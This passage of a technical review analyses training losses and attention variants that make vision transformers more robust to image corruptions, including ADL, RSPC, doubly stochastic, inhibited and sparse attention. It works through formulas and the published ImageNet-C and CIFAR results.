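Two variants of TAP could separate the two effects. The first would compute queries and keys from pooled tokens and values from the original ones, so that pooling could act only through the attention weights within each layer. The second would compute only the values from pooled tokens. If the first variant kept most of the 1.2-point gain, steadier attention would be a likely reason for it. If the second did, TAP would work mainly by smoothing the content that attention combines.

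## Training losses that steady attention

PAAS and TAP add parts to the network, whereas two methods that Guo and colleagues published in 2023 keep the architecture and change only the training loss. The attention diversification loss (ADL) penalises rows of the attention map that resemble one another, and it needs no corrupted images. Reducing sensitivity to patch corruptions (RSPC) occludes some patches of each training image and penalises the model if its internal features change, but its loss contains no attention weights. Each method lowers the mCE of RVT and FAN models by 1.0 to 1.7 points and makes attention maps change less when an image is damaged. It is less clear whether the steadier maps cause the lower error.

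### How ADL scores an attention map

For an attention map with N tokens, ADL first sets every weight below τ/N to zero. This gives the thresholded rows Â(1), …, Â(N), whose average is the mean row m. The loss for the layer is the average cosine similarity between each row and the mean row:

L_layer = (1/N) × [sum of Â(i) · m / (‖Â(i)‖ ‖m‖) over all i]

L_ADL is the average of this value over all layers, and the model trains on

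L = L_CE + λ L_ADL

where L_CE is the cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

With N = 196, the score is 1 if every row puts all its weight on the same token, because the mean row then equals each single row. If every token instead attends only to itself, row i has a 1 at position i and zeros elsewhere, and the mean row has 1/196 at every position. The mean row has length √196/196 = 1/14, and its dot product with any single row is 1/196. The score is therefore (1/196) / (1/14) = 1/14 = 1/√196, or about 0.07.

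Between these extremes, suppose each row still attends to a single token, but the rows divide evenly among G different tokens. The score is then 1/√G:

| Different tokens attended to | ADL score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 14 | 0.27 |
| 49 | 0.14 |
| 196 | 0.07 |

Going from one shared token to five lowers the score by more than half, while going from 49 to 196 lowers it by only 0.07. The loss therefore penalises maps most when all rows rely on the same few tokens. It doesn't penalise a row for attending to only a few tokens, nor does it favour self-attention over other ways of keeping the rows different. If every token attended only to its right-hand neighbour, with the last token attending to the first, the score would also be 0.07.

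The ADL score for perfectly even attention depends on τ, and can be either ideal or the worst possible. Every weight in an even row is 1/196, so at τ = 2 the whole row falls below the cutoff of 2/196 and becomes zero. The cosine similarity is then 0/0, which is undefined. The released code is built on PyTorch, whose standard cosine function returns 0 for such a row. With that convention, an even map would score 0, better than the map in which every token attends to itself. At τ = 1, an even row just reaches the cutoff and is kept, so an even map would score 1, the worst possible value.

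The formula also has no index for attention heads, although each layer has several, so it doesn't show whether training applies ADL to each head or to their average. Suppose a layer has eight heads, of which two attend only along the diagonal (each token to itself) and six spread their attention evenly. In the average of the eight maps, each token gives about 0.25 of its weight to itself and 0.004 to every other token. Thresholding removes the small weights, and the score is 0.07. The two diagonal heads can therefore satisfy ADL for the whole layer if training applies it to the averaged map, but not if training applies it to each head separately.

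### Choosing the threshold and the weight

Guo and colleagues trained FAN-B-Hybrid with ADL, but without TAP, at four thresholds:

| τ | Most tokens in a row that can pass the cutoff | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| no ADL | – | 83.9% | 46.1 |
| 1 | 196 | 83.9% | 45.1 |
| 2 | 98 | 84.0% | 44.4 |
| 3 | 65 | 84.0% | 45.5 |
| 5 | 39 | 83.9% | 45.8 |

The second column follows because each row sums to 1. At τ = 5, for instance, a row that splits its weight evenly over 40 tokens is exempt from the penalty, even if every other row attends to the same 40 tokens. This may be why high thresholds help less. In the published table, the τ = 0 column is labeled "Baseline" and repeats the scores of the model without ADL, so it doesn't show how ADL would perform with no threshold.

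They tried values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for the weight λ. The mCE improved up to λ = 1 and became much worse at 10, which they attribute to interference with the classification loss. This is plausible given the sizes of the two terms. ADL can add at most λ to the total loss, since the cosine similarity of non-negative rows never exceeds 1. A classifier that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1000, or about 6.9. The penalty is small compared with that at λ = 1 but can be larger at λ = 10.

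Guo and colleagues chose τ and λ by mCE on ImageNet-C, the same benchmark they use for their main results. The best setting beats its two neighbours by 0.7 and 1.1 points, but they report only one result per setting, so some of its lead may be luck. Even the worst threshold improves on the baseline, which suggests that the benefit is real, although its exact size is uncertain.

ADL adds no parameters and no computation to the finished model. Compared with TAP, it does less for clean accuracy and more for corrupted images:

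| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9% | 46.1 |
| with TAP | 84.3% | 44.9 |
| with ADL | 84.0% | 44.4 |
| with both | 84.3% | 43.7 |
| RVT-B | 82.6% | 46.8 |
| with TAP | 83.0% | 45.5 |
| with ADL | 82.6% | 45.2 |
| with both | 83.1% | 44.7 |

If one point of mCE again equals about 0.8 points of actual error, corruption lowers FAN-B-Hybrid's accuracy by 20.8 points for the baseline, 19.5 with ADL and 19.3 with both methods. Almost none of ADL's gain comes from better accuracy in general. The two methods' gains also overlap. Their separate mCE gains on FAN-B-Hybrid add up to 2.9 points, but using both methods gains 2.4. On RVT-B, the figures are 2.9 and 2.1.

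### Attention maps after training with ADL

In the published attention maps, models trained with ADL show a diagonal line largely in place of the baseline's vertical lines. Each token gives much of its attention to itself and attends more weakly to the others. Adding TAP to ADL widens the diagonal into a band, because each token also attends to its neighbours. Guo and colleagues found the diagonal in all layers of FAN-B-Hybrid with both methods, and also in the last layer of RVT-B and in a segmentation model.

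TAP raises attention stability on ImageNet, ADL raises it much more, and the combination scores highest, though Guo and colleagues again give no averages. The four versions of FAN-B-Hybrid rank in the same order on stability as on mCE, as one would expect if steadier attention made the model more robust. But four models, two of which share a component with the fourth, are weak evidence for a causal link.

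With TAP and ADL together, the average similarity between the heads of a layer also falls from 0.63 to 0.27. This is a side effect, since ADL compares rows within a map and has no term that pushes heads apart. It could help a model cope with corrupted images, because a corrupted token that dominates one head would no longer dominate the others. Guo and colleagues don't give the figure for ADL alone, so it isn't clear how much of the change is due to TAP.

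### The problem with a diagonal map

A head in which every token attends only to itself has an attention stability of 1, because its attention map is the same for every image. Training with ADL could therefore raise the stability score without making the model better at choosing which parts of an image to combine.

To calculate how large this effect can be, suppose each row of the attention matrix splits its weight between its own token and one token that all rows share. Corrupting the image changes which token they share.

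| Weight on the token itself | Weight on the shared token | ADL score | Attention stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

In all five cases, attention between different tokens is fully concentrated and shifts entirely under corruption. Moving weight onto the diagonal still brings the loss close to its minimum and the stability close to 1. It also reduces the unstable attention's influence on the output, which is a real benefit. But a model could get that benefit by relying less on attention, without having attention that withstands noise.

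Guo and colleagues credit the diagonal pattern for the higher stability and regard it as an advantage. They give two answers to the concern about lost information. First, when they plotted each head in the last layer of the model with TAP and ADL separately, only two of the eight were diagonal, and they describe these two as local filters. The other six have different patterns spread over the whole map and can act as global filters. The averaged maps can still show a diagonal, because two fully diagonal heads out of eight are enough to give every diagonal cell 49 times the weight it would have if attention were spread evenly.

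Only two of the eight heads in that layer are diagonal, which limits how much of the improvement there could be an artefact. Guo and colleagues compute stability for each head separately. If the two diagonal heads became perfectly stable and the other six didn't change, the average stability would rise by at most 0.25. A larger rise would mean that some of the global heads had also become steadier. The averages haven't been published, so nobody can make this comparison. A quick check would be to recompute the score on the released models with the diagonal cells removed, or for the six global heads alone. Other layers would need the same check, since they may have a different number of diagonal heads.

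Guo and colleagues' second answer is that the diagonal pattern resembles a residual connection. They suggest that tokens are more stable when they keep most of their own information, and that the model can still build useful features because weak exchanges between tokens accumulate over many layers. The unchanged clean accuracy supports this last point. However, transformers already have a residual connection around every attention step. A diagonal head adds only a linear function of the token's own content, which the small network that follows could compute by itself.

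It seems more likely that diagonal heads are a way of switching attention off. An attention sink can do this in an ordinary model, but when all rows use the same sink, they are nearly identical, which ADL penalises. If each token attends to itself instead, the head still brings in nothing from other patches, and its rows are as different as they can be. If so, one effect of ADL is to replace a sink that noise can move with a diagonal pattern that it can't. This is a conjecture, since Guo and colleagues don't report value vectors for either kind of head.

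One could test this by training FAN-B-Hybrid without ADL but with two heads per layer fixed to the diagonal, so that each token attends only to itself in those heads. If the mCE fell by about 1.7 points, a stable way to avoid mixing tokens would matter more than diverse attention.

### Training on the patches that matter most

RSPC starts from the finding that occluding a tenth of the patches with noise can greatly disturb both attention and accuracy. During training, a small network C learns to select the patches whose occlusion most changes the features of the classifier F, while F learns to keep those features unchanged.

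For an image x, C produces a mask M with a 0 for each patch to occlude and a 1 for each patch to keep. The occluded image is

x̂ = M · x + (1 − M) · δ

where δ is random noise from a uniform distribution. The alignment loss is the average distance between the features of the two images over all L attention layers:

L_align(x, x̂) = [‖F_1(x) − F_1(x̂)‖ + … + ‖F_L(x) − F_L(x̂)‖] / L

F_l(x) stands for the features after layer l. The full objective sets the two networks against each other:

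min over F, max over C, of the average of L_CE(x) + λ L_align(x, x̂)

Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and fresh noise δ.
2. Let C choose the patches, and build the occluded copies x̂.
3. Update F by a gradient step that lowers L_CE(x) + λ L_align(x, x̂).
4. Update C by a gradient step that raises λ L_align(x, x̂).

C consists of a 16 by 16 convolution, a fully connected layer and a threshold that selects the top-scoring 10 percent of patches, or about 20 out of 196. The threshold's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so C couldn't learn through it. Guo and colleagues use a common workaround, the straight-through estimator, which passes gradients backwards as if the threshold weren't there.

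The classification loss uses only the clean image, while the alignment loss trains the model to process the occluded image as it would the clean one. If the alignment loss were used alone, F could minimize it by computing the same features for every image. The classification loss prevents this, because the model couldn't tell classes apart with those features.

This setup resembles adversarial training, which computes harmful pixel changes for each image and trains on the result. RSPC chooses only the location of the damage, which takes much less computation because C needs a single pass through a very small network. Guo and colleagues estimate that RSPC produces its examples about 80 times faster than even one-step adversarial training, though it still has to run two versions of each image through the classifier. They also compared RSPC on FAN-B-Hybrid with TRADES, a popular adversarial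 method, using one to three attack steps. TRADES took longer to train, reduced clean accuracy considerably and gave only marginal gains on ImageNet-C.

### Which parts of RSPC matter

The choice of patches matters more than the alignment loss, judging by four versions of FAN-B-Hybrid that Guo and colleagues trained:

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| clean images only | 83.9% | 46.1 |
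| clean and occluded images, no alignment | 84.1% | 45.8 |
| alignment, random patches | 84.1% | 45.6 |
| alignment, patches chosen by C | 84.2% | 44.5 |

Aligning features on randomly occluded images lowers the mCE by 0.5 points, only 0.2 more than treating the occluded images as extra training data. Using C to select the patches lowers it by another 1.1 points. Guo and colleagues don't state how they chose the patches in the second row. If they chose them at random, the table lacks an important comparison with a model trained to classify images with C's occlusions but without the alignment loss. Such a model might get much of the benefit from hard training examples alone.

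Guo, Stutz and Schiele, in *Supplementary for “Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers”*, tested two further design choices in RSPC on RVT-B, whose mCE is 46.8 without RSPC and 45.7 with it. Dropping the chosen patches instead of filling them with noise gives 46.3, and training C to raise the classification loss instead of the feature distance gives 46.2. Each change loses about half of the improvement. The first result fits the idea that noise disturbs the features more than a gap does and so makes alignment harder. Guo and colleagues explain the second by saying that the classification loss depends only on the model's final output, so C can raise it without disturbing the layers in between.

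They tuned the share of occluded patches and the weight λ on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They tried occlusion ratios from 0 to 50 percent and λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the best values were 10 percent and 0.005. They kept these values for ImageNet. The ImageNet-C results are therefore less exposed to selection than ADL's, although the comparisons of patch choice and patch filling above did use ImageNet-C.

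### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart. For both, researchers usually report accuracy, so higher is better. Guo and colleagues trained Small models from scratch for 200 epochs, using DeepAugment:

| Model | CIFAR-10, before → after | CIFAR-10-C, before → after | CIFAR-100, before → after | CIFAR-100-C, before → after |
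|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-S | 97.21% → 97.73% | 92.35% → 94.14% | 84.13% → 84.81% | 73.43% → 74.94% |
| FAN-S-Hybrid | 97.69% → 98.06% | 93.14% → 94.59% | 84.92% → 85.30% | 74.19% → 75.72% |

RSPC lowers RVT-S's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 7.65 to 5.86 percent, removing nearly a quarter of the mistakes. It also removes about a fifth of the mistakes on clean CIFAR-10 images, so some of the gain is not specific to corrupted images. But the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy also narrows, from 4.9 to 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and from 10.7 to 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

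On ImageNet, there is an obvious objection to testing RSPC on corruptions that include three kinds of noise. The model sees patches of random noise throughout training, so it could simply have learned to tolerate noise. Guo and colleagues therefore also report an average over the 12 other corruptions:

| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | mCE, before → after | mCE without noise, before → after |
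|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-Ti | 79.2% → 79.5% | 57.0 → 55.7 | 58.9 → 57.5 |
| RVT-S | 81.9% → 82.2% | 49.4 → 48.4 | 51.6 → 50.4 |
| RVT-B | 82.6% → 82.8% | 46.8 → 45.7 | 49.8 → 48.5 |
| FAN-T-Hybrid | 80.1% → 80.3% | 58.3 → 57.2 | 59.8 → 58.4 |
| FAN-S-Hybrid | 83.5% → 83.6% | 48.5 → 47.5 | 50.7 → 49.4 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9% → 84.2% | 46.1 → 44.5 | 48.1 → 46.8 |

In five of the six models, the gain is slightly larger without the noise corruptions than with them, so familiarity with noise can't explain the gain. The exception is FAN-B-Hybrid, which gains 1.6 points on all corruptions and 1.3 without noise. The RVT scores and model sizes match those of RVT*, so RSPC appears to help even when a model already uses PAAS and patch-wise augmentation.

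Training with noise doesn't help the other five models more on noisy images, probably because RSPC replaces whole patches and leaves the others clean, whereas noise in ImageNet-C covers the entire picture and hides none of it completely. RSPC teaches a model to manage without certain patches, which is of little use when all patches have the same damage. Guo and colleagues point to clear gains for RVT-Ti on snow, frost and fog. The gains on snow and frost are easy to understand because both cover parts of the picture.

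ADL and RSPC both help FAN-B-Hybrid most against noise, although ADL uses no noise in training. ADL improves the model by an average of 3.8 points on the three noise types and 1.5 on the other 12, calculated from the errors that Guo and colleagues list for each corruption. The averages in the table imply gains of about 2.8 and 1.3 points for RSPC. The two losses also reach almost the same mCE, 44.4 and 44.5, so they may partly fix the same weakness. Neither paper reports a model trained with both losses, which would show how far the gains add up.

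### Steadier attention and accuracy under occlusion

In one example image with 10 percent of its patches occluded, RSPC raises the similarity between RVT-Ti's attention on the clean and occluded versions from 0.43 to 0.91. A similarity of 0.91 is about what one would expect if attention moved off the occluded patches and otherwise stayed the same. Over the whole ImageNet validation set, similarity also rises, both on average and in the worst cases.

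This result is harder to dismiss than the one for ADL. The published maps show how the centre token distributes its attention, and with RSPC, most regions that get high weights on the clean image keep them under corruption. The maps therefore still have distinct peaks, and the stability doesn't come from tokens that attend only to themselves. But on two images that Guo and colleagues show, the similarity stays below 0.8 and both models' attention shifts visibly, although RSPC still scores higher.

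Guo and colleagues conclude that the gains in robustness "stem from the more stable attention mechanism". Their experiments don't establish this, because the loss acts on features. If training makes the features of a clean and an occluded image nearly the same, the attention maps and the values will both be nearly the same too, and the values could account for most of the improvement.

Accuracy on occluded images gives a rough idea of how much the attention shift mattered:

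| Model | Clean images | Random patches occluded | Patches chosen by C occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-B | 82.6% | 71.4% | 61.4% |
| RVT-B with RSPC | 82.8% | 73.6% | 64.1% |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9% | 73.7% | 62.9% |
| FAN-B-Hybrid with RSPC | 84.2% | 75.2% | 65.2% |

Random occlusion lowers RVT-B's accuracy by 11.2 points without RSPC and 9.2 with it. Occluding the patches chosen by C lowers it by 21.2 points without RSPC and 18.7 with it. RSPC thus removes less than a fifth of the drop in either case. If RSPC steadies attention in RVT-B as much as it did in the RVT-Ti example, most of the errors under occlusion must have a cause other than unstable attention, most likely that the missing patches contained information the model needed.

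Occlusion is also the type of damage that RSPC trains on. The model makes fewer mistakes under fog, blur and compression, which it didn't train on, but the published stability figures don't cover whether its attention is steadier under them. Guo and colleagues have released all six ImageNet models, so measuring this would require no new training.

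## Changing how attention weights are normalized, sharpened or selected

The attention diversification loss penalises attention maps in which all rows put most of their weight on the same tokens, but a model can still produce them. Doubly stochastic attention makes such maps impossible by forcing every column to sum to 1, as every row already does. Other designs subtract part of the attention, flatten it, or restrict which tokens can attend to each other. Several outperform their baselines on corrupted images, though the gains often may have little to do with attention.

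### Doubly stochastic attention

Doubly stochastic attention replaces softmax with Sinkhorn normalization, which alternates between rows and columns:

1. Exponentiate all the logits.
2. Divide each row by its sum.
3. Divide each column by its sum, which slightly disturbs the row sums.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until rows and columns all sum to nearly 1, or until a set number of rounds.

In the three-token example from the first section, softmax gave token 2 a column sum of 1.9 out of a total of 3. Sinkhorn normalization turns the same logits into this map:

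| | from token 1 | from token 2 | from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| output token 1 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| output token 2 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| output token 3 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Output token 3 now gives token 2 the least weight, although token 2 has the highest logit in that row. The other two rows have even higher logits for token 2, so they get most of the weight in its column.

The same limit rules out the vertical lines of an overfocused map. If each of 196 rows puts 0.67 of its weight on one token, that token's column sums to about 131. Sinkhorn normalization caps the column sum at 1, so the token can receive an average of only 1/196 of each row's weight. Individual rows can still be sharp, because a map in which every token attends only to itself satisfies both the row and column constraints.

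Sinkhorn normalization could also steady attention under corruption, because it cancels any shift that a token's logits share across all rows. Adding 6 to every logit in a column multiplies the exponentiated column by e⁶, and the column division removes that factor. If noise turned a patch into an attention sink by raising its logit equally in every row, the final attention map would stay the same. Noise that raises a patch's logit for only some queries would still change the map.

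The drawback of this constraint is that a head with nothing useful to add can no longer direct the attention from every row to one sink token, and a patch that is relevant to every other token can contribute only a little to each.

### Attention as a statistical estimator

The lengths of the keys are one source of logits that are high in every row. The dot product of a query q and a key k can be rewritten as

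q · k = (‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − ‖q − k‖²) / 2

Softmax cancels the term ‖q‖², which is the same throughout a row, and this leaves

A(i,j) ∝ exp(‖k_j‖² / 2√d) × exp(−‖q_i − k_j‖² / 2√d)

The second factor is a Gaussian kernel, which is largest when the key is close to the query. If all keys have the same length, attention is therefore a form of kernel regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a value by averaging nearby data points. Robust-kernel attention builds on this view by limiting the influence of outlying keys, as robust statistics does for outlying measurements. Elliptical attention builds on it by changing how the kernel measures distance, so that some feature directions count more than others.

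The first factor gives a long key extra weight in every row. With d = 64, if two keys are equally far from the query and one has a squared length 96 greater, it gets about 400 times the weight of the other. Sinkhorn normalization removes this advantage completely, because the factor is constant within a column.

Some theory also supports normalizing the columns. *Your Attention Matters* cites Landa, Coifman and Kluger, who found that doubly stochastic normalization of Gaussian kernels is more robust than row normalization to noise whose level varies from point to point. An image with a few occluded patches is similar, though attention compares learned queries and keys, which change during training.

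### Five attention types under fog

Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, who wrote *Your Attention Matters*, compared doubly stochastic attention with softmax and three other types:

- Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately, so a row needn't sum to 1.
- Cosine attention divides queries and keys by their lengths and skips softmax.
- Linear attention replaces the exponential with a simpler function, which avoids computing the full N by N map.

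They trained seven-layer models from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily classified ImageNet classes. Their first experiments used Gaussian noise, but the five types performed too similarly to tell apart, so the later experiments used fog. This matters because Guo and colleagues saw attention shift so much under Gaussian noise.

The table shows how much of its clean accuracy each model kept when it trained on clean images and then classified foggy ones, calculated from the published accuracies:

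| | Softmax | Doubly stochastic | Cosine | Linear | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 76.4% | 72.0% | 76.3% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.5% | 49.0% | 51.6% | 39.1% | 41.7% |
| Imagenette | 81.8% | 84.3% | 74.5% | 76.3% | 72.1% |

Under fog, doubly stochastic attention keeps more of its clean-image accuracy than softmax attention does on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but less on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on foggy images is 67.2 percent against 67.0 for softmax on CIFAR-10, 63.5 against 63.0 on Imagenette, and 29.0 against 33.5 on CIFAR-100.

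Even the advantage on Imagenette may not come from the attention. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues tuned the settings of each type separately, and the resulting models differ in size. On Imagenette, the doubly stochastic model has tokens of length 768 and a hidden layer of 3,072 units after each attention step, while the softmax model has 384 for both. In a standard transformer layout, that gives the doubly stochastic model about 50 million parameters in its layers and the softmax model about 6 million. On CIFAR-100, where all the listed settings are the same for both types, softmax is better on both clean and foggy images. Each result comes from a single training run.

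Doubly stochastic attention looks better when the training images are also foggy. It keeps 95.5 percent of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 81.9 percent on CIFAR-100 and 99.9 percent on Imagenette, compared with 92.0, 80.0 and 94.8 percent for softmax. But this measures how well a model learns to recognise objects in fog that was in its training data, whereas ImageNet-C is meant to test corruptions that were not.

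Sigmoid and cosine attention each address a suspected cause of concentrated attention. Sigmoid attention removes the competition within a row, so a head can add almost nothing without using a sink. Cosine attention prevents keys with large norms from dominating. Neither does clearly better than softmax under fog, and sigmoid attention keeps the least accuracy on Imagenette, even though its model there is as large as the doubly stochastic one. However, fog is only one of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, and these small models may not have had overfocused attention to begin with.

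Linear attention can fail entirely when trained on foggy images. Its published accuracy is 1.0 percent on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random guessing would give 1 percent on CIFAR-100 but 10 percent on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 figure probably reflects a failed run or a reporting error.

### Subtracting attention from the background

Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) argue in *Inhibited Self-Attention* that vision transformers often spread attention over the background and learn to rely on it. Their remedy makes attention more selective, which seems to be the opposite of what would help an overfocused model.

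For each row, inhibited self-attention computes the usual softmax weights p and a second set n, called softmin, which is the softmax of the logits with their signs reversed. It combines them as

weight of token j = max(p_j − α n_j, 10⁻¹⁰)

and divides the results by their total. The inhibition strength α starts at 1, and the model learns it during training. With α = 1, a row of four tokens changes as follows:

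| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax weight | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| softmin weight | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| difference | 0.61 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| final weight | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the logits stay the same, this concentrates attention further. In a row of 196 tokens where one token has a logit of 6 and the rest have 0, that token's share of the attention rises from 67 percent to almost 100 percent.

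However, training with the new formula also changes the logits. When van der Wal and colleagues compared the last layers of the trained models, the plain transformer's logits were widely spread and its attention was mostly concentrated on a few tokens. The inhibited model's logits covered a narrower range, and its attention was more balanced across a group of tokens on the object.

A simple example shows why this can happen. Suppose 40 of 196 patches show the object and have a logit of 1, while the other 156 have a logit of −1. Softmax gives the object 65 percent of the attention. Inhibited attention with α = 1 gives it practically all of it, or 2.5 percent per object patch. For softmax to give the object 99 percent, the gap between the logits would have to grow from 2 to about 6. Scaling the logits up that far also magnifies the differences between object patches, so one of them can easily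 receive most of the row's attention.

Sharpening can help even if concentrated attention is the problem, because attention can favour the object over the background without favouring one object patch over the others. Guo and colleagues criticise the dominance of a few tokens, which inhibited attention seems to reduce.

The cutoff may create a new instability. With α = 1, a token keeps its weight only if its softmax weight exceeds its softmin weight. In a row of nearly equal logits, this removes about half the tokens, however small the differences. If the clean and noisy copies of an image gave such a row unrelated, normally distributed logits that were all close to 0, the two softmax rows would be almost identical, but the inhibited rows would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.32. A learned α below 1 would weaken this effect.

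Van der Wal and colleagues trained each model three times. Inhibition barely changed the ImageNet accuracy of a Small vision transformer (from 78.9 to 79.0 percent) and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 39.4 to 40.4 percent. For DeiT-S, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 42.2 to 42.9 percent. In both model families, the inhibited version also had the lowest relative mCE (the smallest drop in accuracy under corruption) on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-C̄, a second benchmark of image corruptions. Van der Wal and colleagues scale corruption errors by those of the plain model instead of AlexNet's, so their scores aren't comparable with the mCE values of FAN or RVT.

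They didn't show that this smaller drop comes from better-placed attention. They measured placement only on clean images with outlined objects, by computing the share of attention that lands on the object. When they counted only the strongest attention, the inhibited model's share was more than 25 points higher than the plain model's. They also tested the Differential Transformer, which subtracts one softmax map from another and needs additional queries and keys. It came within about 5 points of the inhibited model on this measure, but its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 39.2 percent, slightly below the plain model's. A model that focuses on the object in clean images therefore doesn't necessarily do better on unusual ones.

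### Flattening attention with a temperature

A simpler and older remedy, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2022, flattens every row. It divides all the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before softmax:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / (T√d)) V

They tried temperatures up to 1.3. In an attention row of 196 tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 reduces the weight of a token whose logit is 6 higher than all the others from 67 to 34 percent. If the logit is 10 higher, the weight only drops from 99.1 to 91.8 percent.

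Raising the temperature made DeiT harder to fool with adversarial patches and hardly changed its clean accuracy. It also helped LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, but helped Swin very little. Gu and colleagues had found Swin about as resistant to these patches as convolutional networks, probably because of its small, shifting windows.

Gu and colleagues tested the temperature only against adversarial patches, and it would probably help less against noise or blur. Like a uniform multiplier in PAAS, it doesn't change which token scores highest. It would also return some attention to damaged patches that the model had learned to ignore. If 32 damaged patches have a logit of 0 and 164 intact ones have a logit of 2, the damaged patches get 2.6 percent of the attention at T = 1 and 4.0 percent at T = 1.3.

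### A different sparse pattern for each head

*Fibottention* (Rahimian, Govind and colleagues, 2024) fixes in advance which patches can attend to each other. It numbers the patches row by row, and each head allows attention only between patches whose numbers are certain distances apart. These distances follow a Fibonacci-like sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Each head uses a different sequence from the Wythoff array, which contains every positive whole number exactly once, so no two heads share a distance.

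Each head also has a maximum distance, which grows from 5 in the first head to 65 in the last. With 12 heads, this gives patterns such as:

| Head | Allowed distances | Most patches a patch can attend to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4, 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6, 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 14, 23 | 4 |
| 12 | 30, 49 | 4 |

On a 14 by 14 grid, a distance of 14 connects a patch to the ones directly above and below it. The model shuffles the patterns among the heads in each layer and computes only about 2 percent of all query-key pairs.

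Because the masks are symmetric, a patch in the first pattern can receive attention from at most eight other patches and the class token. Its column in the attention map can sum to at most 9, or 5 in the other patterns shown, compared with almost 200 in an unrestricted map. Every patch can still attend to the class token in every head, but not to itself, since 0 isn't an allowed distance. This makes the class token the obvious place for a head to send unneeded attention. It could become a sink with a fixed place in the sequence, much like a register, although Rahimian and colleagues don't examine this.

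Rahimian and colleagues trained a Base-sized vision transformer on clean CIFAR images, with and without the masks, and tested it on 19 corruptions at five severities. The masked model was more accurate at every severity on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, but it was also far more accurate on clean images. In the main comparison, clean accuracy rose from 84.2 to 91.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 59.4 to 70.7 percent on CIFAR-100. Another table gives 89.5 and 64.9 percent for what appears to be the same masked model, still well above the baseline.

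Much of the gain on corrupted images probably comes from this general improvement. Vision transformers learn poorly from small datasets, and a mask that favours short distances gives them some of the local structure they would otherwise have to learn. On the much larger ImageNet, the masks lowered clean accuracy from 75.9 to 75.5 percent. Comparing the ImageNet models with and without masks on ImageNet-C would measure robustness better, because their clean accuracy is nearly the same.

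The choice of pattern matters. A random mask of similar sparsity lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 80.7 percent, while a mask with the same local pattern in every head raised it to 87.8 percent. The heads' outputs differed more from one another with Fibottention than with any other mask tested. Guo and colleagues saw a similar change with TAP and ADL. Neither result shows whether more varied heads make a model more robust.

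### Selecting tokens with a model of eye movements

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that selects its tokens for each image. The design adds two parts to every DeiT block, both loosely based on human vision.

The foveation module represents each token at three scales: the original token, the output of a small convolution, and the output of a second convolution applied to that result. Each scale supplies a third of the numbers in every query, key and value. The fixation module then computes two scores from each query and selects the token if the first score is higher. Only selected tokens go through attention and the small network that follows, while the others pass to the next block unchanged. An additional loss keeps the share of selected tokens close to a chosen budget.

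Selection sets the attention weights in the columns of excluded tokens to zero. Attention then falls on fewer tokens, and a few of these can still dominate.

Akkaya and colleagues trained on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and tested on the matching part of ImageNet-C. The retention rates here are calculated from their accuracies, all for Small models:

| Model | Tokens selected | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Retention rate |
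|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | all | 80.9% | 56.0% | 69% |
| 20 percent budget | 29% | 75.4% | 48.2% | 64% |
| 30 percent budget | 37% | 80.0% | 54.5% | 68% |
| 50 percent budget | 56% | 81.9% | 57.8% | 71% |
| 70 percent budget | 81% | 83.1% | 59.9% | 72% |
| full budget | all | 84.5% | 62.9% | 74% |

At half budget, the model is 1.8 points more accurate than DeiT-S on corrupted images and needs about 35 percent less computation. With all tokens selected, its accuracy advantage is 6.9 points. The improvement therefore comes from the multi-scale convolutions, and selecting fewer tokens reduces it. Selecting fewer tokens also lowers the retention rate, so lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the loss under corruption.

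Convolutions helped DeiT much more than FAN-B-Hybrid, where adding 3 by 3 convolutions lowered mCE by only 0.2 points. The architectures may explain this difference, since FAN-B-Hybrid already has convolutional early stages, while DeiT has no convolutions beyond the step that cuts the image into patches. The two experiments also used different datasets and placed the convolutions differently.

At the highest severity, the half-budget model's accuracy is 8.0 points higher than DeiT-S's for JPEG compression and 4.8 points higher for fog, but 5.0 points lower for defocus blur and 4.9 points lower for reduced contrast.

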